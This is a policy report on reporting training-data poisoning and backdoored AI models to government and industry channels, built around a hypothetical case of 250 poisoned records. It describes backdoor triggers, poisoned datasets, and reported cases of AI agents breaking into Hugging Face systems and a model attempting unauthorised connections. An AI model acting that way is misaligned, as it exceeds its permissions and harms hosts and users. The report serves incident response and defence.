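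The FBI investigates crimes, and companies can report to its field offices or online. With a court's approval, it can obtain records from the firm that registered the domain and seize the domain itself. No other body discussed here is better placed to find out who planted the 250 records. The FBI depends heavily on evidence that site owners and hosting firms routinely delete, so the company should report early if it suspects a crime, and ask the site owner to keep the access logs. An investigation and a quick public warning can conflict, because the attacker learns from the warning that somebody has noticed.

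Poisoning won't always fit the crimes that investigators know best. In June 2026 President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under the laws on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud. An attacker who puts false text on their own website and waits for crawlers to collect it hasn't broken into a computer. Prosecutors might still make a fraud case, but they would have to prove the attacker's intent, which is hard to do from text.

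If an intruder breaks into a dataset host and alters data, the FBI can investigate the unauthorised entry as well as the poisoning. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the public datasets and open-weight models in use, said that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and reached some of its internal datasets and credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). But a break-in isn't always the work of a criminal. OpenAI said that its own models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems during internal tests in July 2026.

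The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, has since formed a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Some companies may hesitate to report an attack because the department that would pursue their attacker could also bring a civil case against them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main contact for AI developers who want their models tested. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its duties include looking for backdoors in AI systems from rival countries, so it is the most relevant American body when the poison seems to come from the open-weight model itself. NIST also gained experience with backdoor detectors through the TrojAI programme.

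Open-weight models can raise this sort of suspicion. In a letter of November 17, 2026, members of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) described a security test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in which a Chinese-made Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without permission. They added that this didn't establish deliberate malice. Settling that question requires repeated tests by people who can recognise normal model behaviour, and CAISI is better equipped to run them than an emergency desk. However, CAISI isn't set up to contain an incident, and testing won't help a hospital decide what to do immediately.

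### The AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. ISACs are member organisations through which an industry swaps threat information, and banks, hospitals and water companies have long had them. The plan gave the job of setting up the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

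At an industry event on February 3, 2026, Andersen told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was circulating in the government and that he knew of no launch date for the AI-ISAC, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials had not yet decided how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they didn't want to duplicate what companies already do among themselves. The center appears not to have opened by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, so the company can't report to it.

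The delay is partly bureaucratic, but it is also reasonable, because it is hard to decide who should belong to an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an infrastructure sector. A bank clearly belongs in the banks' ISAC. The obvious members of an AI-ISAC are the large developers, several of which already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. In the invented incident, though, a small company, some hospitals, a dataset host and a website hold the evidence. An AI-ISAC limited to large developers would miss nearly all of it, while one open to everyone who uses AI would be very large, and its members would probably be less candid.

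Dataset hosts and makers of popular open-weight models would be the most useful first members of a group that shares poisoning warnings, because one warning to either can reach thousands of downstream users. Hospitals can stay in their own ISAC if someone passes warnings between the two groups.

### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI's security risks. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported the next day that the group is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. CISA does similar work, but the announcement didn't mention it. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that public discussion of the group still left CISA out. Experts told Geller that without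 CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. According to EconoTimes, he said at the first meeting that members had created three subcommittees, one to work with private infrastructure operators, one to deal with incident reporting and response, and one to examine law enforcement. The task force met again on November 12 and discussed, but did not adopt, ways to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the timing was awkward because the 2015 Sharing Act, which protects companies that share certain threat information, was due to expire the following month.

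Five days after that meeting, the senators urged Clayton to bring in CISA and NIST, along with AI developers (including open-source ones), security companies and infrastructure operators. Their request suggests that CISA's place in the group was still unclear in mid-November. CISA's absence from public discussion does not prove it was shut out, and its staff may well be contributing in private. But a company deciding where to send a report can only go by public information, and the task force has not announced a channel for receiving reports.

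The task force is also concentrating on a different problem, "AI-powered attacks," in which the attacker uses AI, for instance to find flaws in software. In data poisoning, AI is the target, and the attacker may use only a text editor. If the subcommittee on reporting builds its rules around AI-powered attacks, they might not cover someone who wrote 250 bad records by hand. A definition that also covered attacks on AI systems would avoid this, and would be easy to add while the rules are still under discussion.

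### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Gold Eagle, an existing federal clearinghouse, sounds more promising. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days from June 2 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The order required the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators on a voluntary basis. The White House announced the launch on July 14. CyberScoop reported that by then the clearinghouse was already receiving intelligence on vulnerabilities and deciding which to patch first.

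The order defines the clearinghouse's job narrowly as coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities so that organisations don't duplicate each other's scans, confirming that the flaws are real, and helping to distribute patches. The "AI" in the clearinghouse's name mostly refers to the tools that find the flaws. The White House, as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, says the clearinghouse will "leverage frontier AI capabilities" and send defenders prioritised information on threats and fixes.

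A software vulnerability in this sense is a mistake in code that somebody can correct once and send to every user. Poisoned data doesn't fit that definition, because the code around a poisoned model may have no mistakes, and the fault is spread across billions of parameters. The developer usually can't send out a small correction and has to retrain the model or go back to an older one. Everyone else who built on the same dataset has to do the same for their own model.

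The two problems sometimes overlap. One kind of backdoor in Microsoft's scanner tests made a model write insecure code. If a poisoned coding assistant had put the same flaw into widely used software, Gold Eagle would be a good place to report the flaw, but it would not deal with the assistant. Its scope could grow, since the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found that important questions about the initiative were still open at the end of July.

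### ANCHOR-CI and the council it replaced

Besides handling urgent reports, government and industry have to agree in advance on who contacts whom and which warnings hospitals can use. For nearly twenty years, much of that work went through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006.

CIPAC's main value was its exemption from a US law on advisory committees, which requires groups that give the government collective advice to announce their meetings, balance their membership and keep public records. Few companies want to discuss their weaknesses in a public meeting. The exemption let councils for each of the 16 recognised infrastructure sectors meet officials in private and at short notice.

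Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended CIPAC in March 2025. The official notice is dated March 12, according to CISA's archived page *CIPAC 2022 Charter Renewal* (2023). The decision "frustrated and alarmed" infrastructure operators, Smart Cities Dive reported. Companies could still share threats through the JCDC or the NSA, but the sector councils could no longer give the government a joint opinion without triggering the open-meeting rules, a former CISA official wrote in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. The think tank FDD wrote in *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) that there had been no formal framework for more than a year.

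On July 1, 2026, the department published a notice creating the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has the same exemption, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, which quotes the notice. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI. It will run for two years unless the Secretary extends it, according to CISA's announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

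ANCHOR-CI keeps the sector councils and adds councils for single industries, for regions and for problems that cross sectors. The cross-sector councils suit data poisoning best, since one poisoned dataset can affect a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at the same time. The former CISA official gives AI threats as an example of what such a council might cover, though CISA would still have to create it. Andersen has also said that CIPAC never had an explicit focus on cyber security.

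CISA also has much more control than before. Under CIPAC, the sector councils largely chose their own members and leaders. CISA now has to approve both, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, written by a former CISA official who runs an organisation for cross-sector cooperation. This could help AI firms, cloud providers and data centre operators, which had no obvious place in the old sectors and might have waited years for an invitation. It could also make members less willing to criticise CISA. Much depends on bylaws that the notice leaves for later, including rules on how meetings will run and what records CISA will keep.

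ANCHOR-CI is an advisory body, not a place to report an attack. It gives "group advice and recommendations" to the Secretary, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). The company should email the JCDC about its 250 records, and might later ask a council to consider why nobody could reach every user of the dataset.

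### Whether to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

A more ambitious proposal would make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency for cyber threats. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov made the proposal in an August report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

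Their main argument is that many services now depend on a few models, so one successful attack could spread through several sectors at once. If someone poisoned a popular base model, for example, every downstream model could inherit the backdoor. Maksimov favours CISA because it already leads eight sectors and has experience with problems that span sectors. Matt Hayden, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Johnson that the government gives a designated sector priority and offers its members services, often free, including help with incidents, security software and threat intelligence.

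Hayden was less sure that AI needs its own sector. He expects at least the most advanced models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but thinks existing sectors such as information technology might cover them. The space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who would lead, and the Treasury's control of Gold Eagle shows that CISA would have rivals.

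Johnson's description of the proposed sector includes model designs, model weights, chips, data centres and the systems that run models, but doesn't mention public datasets, where the hypothetical attack began. A website whose comment section feeds a training set would be even harder to regard as critical infrastructure. CISA, which provides the free services, would also be taking on a large and technically difficult sector with about a thousand fewer people than it had in early 2025.

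The case for designation is therefore stronger for protecting large models and data centres than for catching poisoned data. Hospitals and government services are already recognised sectors, so the company's customers can get help now. The dataset host would gain the most if the definition includes it. Making sure the proposal covers it seems worthwhile, but Congress or the administration could get much of the same benefit sooner by paying for a few more AI specialists at CISA.

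### Britain and Australia

A British company would have an easier choice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes reports of cyber incidents from the whole economy and is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so it combines much of the work that the US divides between CISA and the NSA. NCSC staff who receive the suspicious domain can ask colleagues whether they have seen it before.

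The NCSC keeps its hands-on help for serious cases. In the year to August 2025 it dealt with 429 incidents and judged 204 of them nationally significant. A company that has found one odd answer from its AI system and a cluster of strange records in its data would probably get general advice at first. The police and the National Crime Agency handle any criminal investigation.

Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to CAISI. It belongs to the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models and does research, including the 250-document study with Anthropic. Its researchers probably know as much about poisoning as anyone in government. But it is neither a regulator nor an emergency service, so a company would normally report to the NCSC and hope that the institute's experts help determine whether a model has a backdoor.

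Australia's cyber security centre is also part of its signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and runs a 24-hour hotline. A separate National Cyber Security Coordinator leads the government's response to major incidents. Australia only announced its AI safety institute in November 2025, so it probably has less expertise on poisoned models than Britain.

These arrangements save a company time, especially if it has no security lawyer and has never spoken to an intelligence agency. They also mean that anyone who reports a problem is giving information to an intelligence agency. Some companies will mind, especially those with foreign customers, and they are more likely to report to a civilian agency such as CISA. Neither model removes the need for international sharing. The poisoned dataset could have users in fifty countries, so the company should report at home and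 ask its own agency to alert the others. The American, British and Australian agencies have already worked together to write *AI Data Security*.

### Choosing a first contact

In the hypothetical incident, the company should write to the JCDC and tell the federal customer's security office on the same day. It can also tell the FBI once it has reason to suspect a crime. Each message should name the other recipients so that agencies don't count the same tip twice. The table covers only government contacts, and the company should still speak to its customers and the dataset host directly.

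| What the company has found | First government contact |
| --- | --- |
| Suspicious records in a public dataset, with no known harm | CISA, through the JCDC |
| A poisoned model in use at a civilian federal agency | That agency's security office and CISA |
| A poisoned model in use by the military or a defence contractor | The customer's security office and the NSA's AI centre |
| A break-in, an extortion demand or a likely suspect | The FBI, with a copy to CISA |
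| Signs that the backdoor came from the open-weight model | CAISI for testing, and CISA if the model is in use |
| A software flaw written by a poisoned coding assistant | Gold Eagle for the flaw, CISA for the assistant |
| Dangerous advice that reached patients | The health regulator for the harm, CISA for the poison |
| A company based in Britain or Australia | The national cyber security centre |

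## Sharing among companies

Companies can also warn each other about poisoned datasets through an agreement among six large American AI developers, a reporting scheme attached to a public catalogue of attacks, and the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that banks and hospitals already use. All three formally cover data poisoning, but there is little public evidence that companies have used any of them to warn about a real poisoned dataset.

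### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on March 28, 2025. All six members signed, and they are still the only participants. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what rivals could share and what legal protection they needed. They had also tried sharing on a small scale when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

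The agreement covers three categories of information. The Forum names data poisoning as an example in the first.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What might fit from the invented incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs crafted to fool a model, data poisoning | The trigger, and how the 250 records plant the backdoor |
| Threats | Possible attackers, methods of attack, cyber-threat indicators | The web domain and any account behind the records |
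| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | Nothing |

The company in the incident can't use the channel because it isn't a member, and its case might not qualify anyway. The agreement covers risks unique to frontier AI (the most advanced models), and the Forum limits it to serious risks to national security and public safety. A backdoor in a small company's hospital product probably falls outside those limits. The case would fit much better if the same domain turned up in the pre-training data of a member's next large model.

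Members also face limits on how they can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including improving defences against data poisoning and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. A member that learned of the bad domain could therefore search its own training data for it, but the list doesn't include warning the dataset host. The member could presumably ask the sender for permission, but the host would keep distributing the poisoned records in the meantime.

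### What the members have shared

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at the agreement in late 2025 and called the details of its implementation and use "unclear" (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The May brief added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but did not describe any. In June the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that all six members were party to the agreement and that the Forum ran a private channel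 for sharing vulnerabilities and threat intelligence (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

No poisoning case is publicly known to have been shared under the agreement. In its public accounts, the Frontier Model Forum mentions poisoning only as something members may share information about or defend against. None of the issue briefs listed in the Forum's *Publications* from January 2025 to July 2026 has a title that mentions poisoning. This is fairly weak evidence that members haven't shared any cases, because the channel is confidential and a member that found poison in its training data might want to keep it quiet.

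The best evidence that members use the channel at all concerns adversarial distillation rather than data poisoning. This is a practice in which somebody sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers, against the terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but it is much more specific than anything the Forum has published.

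The same companies could reuse much of their system for sharing information to warn each other about poisoning, since a list of suspicious domains can be sent in much the same way as a list of suspicious accounts. But they may have less reason to share. Copying threatens each developer's business directly, and a developer can look for it in its own customer traffic. A developer may never notice poison in public data, and if it does, it can drop the records without telling anyone.

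### MITRE's catalogue and reporting scheme

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Security teams use it as a shared vocabulary. The July 2026 version (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) sorts attacks into 16 tactics, or attackers' goals, such as getting into a system or keeping access to it. Each tactic has a set of techniques for achieving it.

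MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists training data poisoning as AML.T0020. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* defines it as changing the data or its labels to embed a weakness that the attacker can activate later. If a company includes that number in a report, companies in other industries and countries can identify the kind of attack.

MITRE also grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, where realised means that real attackers have used the technique. PromptRiskDB, a site that copies ATLAS entries, lists poisoning training data as "realized". PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers the separate technique of publishing a poisoned dataset for others to download, which is only "demonstrated". PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* describes a similar exercise with a model, in which researchers from Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave a false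 fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face.

An ATLAS number identifies a method, so it doesn't tell a developer which dataset to check. MITRE's incident-sharing scheme could. MITRE (2024) launched it that October after working with more than 15 companies, and it operates as follows:

1. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, whether it was an attack or an accident.
2. MITRE removes identifying details and keeps the technical ones. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, list the useful facts as the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how somebody detected the incident.
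3. MITRE considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group.
4. Members of the group receive the anonymised reports.

IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) said that organisations receive membership in exchange for submitting incidents, but MITRE itself says only that it will consider submitters for membership. The scheme accepts reports of data poisoning, since Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* lists model tampering and the injection of malicious data among the things companies can report in confidence.

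The company has good reason to submit a report through this channel, because doing so takes little effort and no other industry channel described here is as open to small firms. But the report is unlikely to reach everyone who downloaded the dataset, because only members receive the anonymised version.

It is also hard to tell how many incidents the scheme receives. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) gives no figure, but it reports that the wider project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and has produced its first rapid report on an emerging incident. The paper lists 16 contributing companies, mostly banks, security firms and consultancies. They include one large hospital operator, HCA Healthcare, and only one member of the Frontier Model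 Forum, Microsoft.

### What the finance and health ISACs do

FS-ISAC, the banks' ISAC, addressed data poisoning early. Its 2024 paper *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* warned that any model trained on a poisoned public dataset could be poisoned too. It advised banks to find out how a dataset's owners check new material, scan the data themselves, and record which version they used. It added that the only sure way to remove the effects of bad records is to retrain the model.

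Hospitals got the same paper through their own ISAC in September 2025, when Health-ISAC's *FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025) offered it and six others to members. The paper was 19 months old by then, although its label had allowed anyone to share it from the start. Such a delay does little harm when the information is general advice, but it would have made a list of poisoned domains nearly useless as a warning.

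More recently, banks have been worrying about attackers who use AI to find flaws in software. FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, an update of an April 2026 advisory, covers this threat, and none of its twelve recommended actions is about poisoning. The closest is to wait before adopting new open-source software or models, so that flaws can come to light. Waiting would also help against a backdoored model, but only if someone tests the model during the delay and shares the results. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, which began in July 2026 for the most important British financial firms, likewise deals with using advanced AI for cyber defence.

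Health organisations have concentrated on their suppliers, which makes sense for buyers who never see the training data. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*, a Health-ISAC report of July 2026 urged these organisations to demand more information about training data and to write incident reporting into contracts. In the invented incident, such a clause could mean that the other hospitals hear about the backdoor from the company instead of having to find it themselves. Many suppliers apparently disclose little at present. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) says they leave AI-specific risks, such as leaks of training data, unreported.

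The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an advisory body of more than 480 organisations, has also worked on how hospitals should respond after an attack. In *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025), the council promised playbooks for early 2026 that would cover model poisoning, including how to contain a compromised model and keep backups that staff can verify. It published its governance guide in June 2026, and *Health Sector Publishes Framework for AI Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) lists data poisoning among the risks the guide addresses.

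Nearly all of this is general advice about poisoning rather than warnings about particular datasets. An ISAC may have privately sent its members such a warning. It could do so quickly, since FS-ISAC holds calls with its members within hours of an incident's announcement. A hospital involved in the incident could ask Health-ISAC to alert the company's other customers, and should agree on the wording with the company first if that doesn't cause much delay.

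### Who is left out

Dataset hosts are the most serious omission. If one of the Forum's six members had found the bad domain a year earlier, it could have told the other five, and all six would have dropped the records. But the host would not have known about the problem and would have kept distributing the records, so the company in the incident would still have trained on all 250.

Some of the Forum's members release open-weight models, but other makers of such models don't belong to it. Any of these could miss a warning and publish a backdoored model that small companies then build on. Small companies are also outside the Forum, although they have the fewest people to look for poisoned data and would gain the most from other people's searches.

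The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the most capable models. It would do much less about poisoned public data, because a seventh or eighth large developer would add another training set to the group, but not the source of the data.

Foreign laboratories are harder to include. Chinese developers make some of the most widely used open-weight models, and many of them presumably train on the same public web pages as American companies. But the Forum's members are using their channel to catch Chinese companies copying their models, so they are unlikely to invite those companies in. There is also a security risk, because an attacker with contacts in the group would learn which domains had been discovered. The dataset host can still help users in every country by removing the records and posting a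 notice, without anyone having to share the evidence behind the decision.

Reports can also reach the right people without anyone having to join a group. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, an open-source system that automatically sends a single flaw report to developers, coordinating bodies and databases. The system is a demonstration designed for independent researchers, who mostly find flaws in models. To handle poisoning, it would also need to send reports to dataset hosts.

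### A new body or the existing ones

Some experts want a dedicated organisation to fill these gaps, such as the AI-ISAC that the White House proposed in 2025. The agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) offers some support for this idea. Its contributors, from the research organisation RAND, the security company Irregular and several other institutions, call for "dedicated, trusted systems" through which AI companies, other industries and government would share threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons.

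The priorities came from interviews with senior experts and a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined the candidates and scored them. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be in practice, and the team combined the scores into a measure of cost-effectiveness. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. An open library of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, and playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third.

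The panel had only fourteen people, so the exact ranks deserve little weight. Some contributors also disclose financial interests. Two co-founded Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to AI companies and governments, and hold equity in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the ranking method. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured these businesses. The disclosure links Irregular's services to the recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships, but not to information sharing, so the conflict matters less here than elsewhere in the agenda.

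The experts scored information sharing highly as a goal, but that doesn't mean they support creating a new institution for it. Gekker and colleagues advise building on existing security arrangements and adding new ones only where AI requires them.

Meserole argued the opposite to Congress in June, saying that policymakers should help existing channels handle information about advanced AI because building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. These channels included the Forum's agreement, the ISACs and companies' voluntary links with CAISI. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets companies share. He has a stake because he runs one of these channels, but he is right about speed. Health-ISAC can already reach hospitals, while a new body would have to recruit them first.

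The disagreement is largely about whether existing groups will admit the organizations that matter for dealing with poisoning, such as dataset hosts. The banks' and hospitals' groups have no obvious reason to admit them, and the Forum is looking for more companies like its current members. If that doesn't change, there is a strong case for a dedicated body that admits dataset hosts.

A simpler arrangement is worth trying first. The Forum could allow members to send only an indicator, such as a domain or a file hash, to the affected dataset host, without naming the source or explaining how they found it. MITRE could do the same with the reports it receives, and the ISACs could pass the host's notice to their members. This requires no new institution and would have been enough to get the 250 records removed from the dataset.

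## Writing a report that others can use

The dataset host needs only a domain name or a list of hashes to remove the poisoned records. CISA's analysts will also want to know how sure the company is, and the maker of the open-weight model will want a test it can repeat. One report can serve all of them if the company includes what each needs and marks who may see each part.

### CISA's checklists

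CISA's AI playbook, which grew out of two exercises with companies and other governments, is a good starting point. It has a filled-in example and two checklists. One checklist covers handling restrictions, meaning who may see the information and what they may do with it. The other covers the information itself, and CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) reprints it as a tear-off form.

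CISA's form has nine groups of questions, and several suit data poisoning well. CISA asks whether the sender got the information directly or from another organisation, which helps to prevent one tip about a domain from being counted as several. It also asks whether the malicious activity is confirmed or only suspected, which prompt and response show the attack working, and whether anyone has gone back to an earlier version of the model.

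The form is weaker on data. One line is for "model information about the training dataset", but the details listed after it, such as name, version and architecture, all describe the model. A company could answer every question without naming the dataset. Data provenance appears only as an example of effects on the supply chain. Other questions, about registry behaviour, changed file extensions and emptied recycle bins, are carried over from ordinary malware reporting and don't apply to text on a web page.

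The playbook leaves out dangers to life and health, damage to property and the environment, and questions of fairness and ethics. A company whose poisoned model gave worse advice about one ethnic group would have to deal with the discrimination separately.

In CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, Sam Kinch, a former Homeland Security official who now works for the security company Tanium, praised the checklist. Kinch also warned that reports from companies and local governments have often taken weeks or months to reach other federal agencies from the department. That delay is a good reason to write a report that makes sense on its own, so that the company can send it to several recipients at once.

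### The playbook's two case studies

Neither of the playbook's case studies involved data poisoning, though both have something in common with it.

Clearview AI sells a facial recognition tool that searches photos collected from the web. In 2020 an outside researcher found that a wrong setting let anyone register for an account on the company's password-protected code repository. The repository contained keys to cloud storage that held about 70,000 video samples and copies of the company's apps. Someone with that access might be able to alter training data, so a poisoning attack could begin this way. There is no public sign that anyone did so, and Clearview could fix the problem by correcting the setting and replacing the keys. If an intruder had changed the data, a useful report would also have to say which records changed and which models had trained on them.

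The second case is closer and involves PyTorch, a free software library that many developers use to build AI models. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component that PyTorch's test version needed. Installation software fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one, and the malicious package then stole system details and files, including login keys, from Linux computers.

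In the PyTorch attack, as in data poisoning, the attacker put something harmful in a public source and waited for developers to download it automatically. PyTorch's warning named the package and gave the dates, December 25 to 30, so users could tell whether they were affected. A dataset host could likewise give a version number and a range of download dates. The repair was simpler than for data poisoning, though, because users could uninstall the package and replace their keys without retraining a model.

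### What a poisoning report needs

An ordinary cyber report identifies some malicious software and the computers it reached. A poisoning report has to identify particular records in a dataset and connect them to the behaviour of a model, perhaps through other models in between. It therefore needs some extra details:

- the dataset's name and exact version, since an earlier version may be clean
- a hash of each suspect record
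- the web address each record came from and the date of collection, since the page may have changed
- the suspected trigger, including any variants that failed
- what the model does with the trigger and without it
- the affected models, what they were built from, and any downstream models built from them
- a test that reproduces the effect
- how confident the sender is in each claim

The company should hash each record exactly as the host published it and name the hashing method. If it strips out extra spaces before hashing, none of its hashes will match the host's copy. It should also include the source addresses, because other developers may have cleaned the text in their own way.

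The company should report how many times it tried the trigger, how many times the trigger worked, and the model's settings, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a trigger works one time in twenty, a partner who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the company reports only that the trigger works, the partner could easily dismiss a real backdoor.

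Customers can help by saving evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It also notes that the company running a system can't always monitor everything users put into it. A hospital that sees a strange answer should save the whole conversation and any documents the system retrieved, because the trigger could be in any of them.

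A report should state a confidence level for each claim, because a single overall rating would hide the differences between them. The company might be almost certain that a phrase causes the bad answer and fairly sure which training records led the model to give it, but have no idea who wrote those records.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) suggests describing vulnerabilities and incidents separately and letting people link one to many of the other. If several hospitals reported bad answers caused by the same poisoned dataset, the dataset would have one vulnerability record, and each hospital's bad answer would have an incident record linked to it. Hospitals that reported later wouldn't have to describe the dataset again.

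Bieringer and colleagues developed their scheme from calls with twelve experts. It records the exact version of the model, whether the weakness came from data, model weights or code, and whether other systems might be affected. When three of the researchers labelled the same five incidents, their labels overlapped by 71% on average. They disagreed, among other things, about whether an incident could affect other systems, which is one of the most important questions for poisoning. A list of known downstream models would be more useful than the sender's opinion on that question.

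Early reviewers called the scheme bureaucratic and said the reporter wouldn't know some of the requested information or the company wouldn't want to share it. The same could be true of the eight details above, so the company should send what it has and mark the rest as unknown.

### Formats that software can read

Reports need a consistent format so that an organisation receiving thousands of them can use software to find those that mention the same dataset. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard reporting requirements as a significant gap and propose their own template. Two existing formats can represent parts of a poisoning report.

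In March 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a general format for reporting AI incidents in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2*. The format has 30 fields, eight of them mandatory. An optional field covers how the training data is linked to the incident, but it takes free text, so software can't reliably pick out a dataset's name or version. The published schema, which software uses to read the record, also has missing commas and other errors that developers would have to fix before using it. The sender must give a physical address, which is awkward for a company that wants to stay anonymous.

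ETSI may publish a more suitable format. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) acknowledges that AI safety and AI security have different reporting needs, and lists a third part called the "Security Container". Bieringer and colleagues say that ETSI chose their scheme as the basis for its standard. The general record mostly follows an OECD framework, so the scheme's more detailed questions about data and weights would most naturally go in the security part.

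Security teams already exchange ordinary threat information in STIX, a format maintained by the standards group OASIS. *STIX Version 2.1* handles domains, file hashes, dates and confidence scores well, but it has no standard object for a dataset or a backdoor trigger. OASIS requires anyone who adds new kinds of information to publish a definition of the extension. A large company or an ISAC can manage this, but other organisations' software may ignore the new fields until somebody updates it.

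| Detail | ETSI's general record | STIX 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset and version | Free text | Needs an extension |
| Record hashes | Free text or a linked file | Made for files, not single records |
| Source addresses and dates | Free text, plus the date of the first incident | Standard fields |
| Trigger | Free text | Needs an extension |
| Behaviour | Free text | Free text |
| Models and their descendants | Product name and version; the rest in free text | Software name and version; no standard term for "fine-tuned from" |
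| Reproducible test | Free text | Free text |
| Confidence | No field of its own | A score from 0 to 100 |

Software can also add the catalogue numbers of attack techniques to a report. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts a version of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue for MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information.

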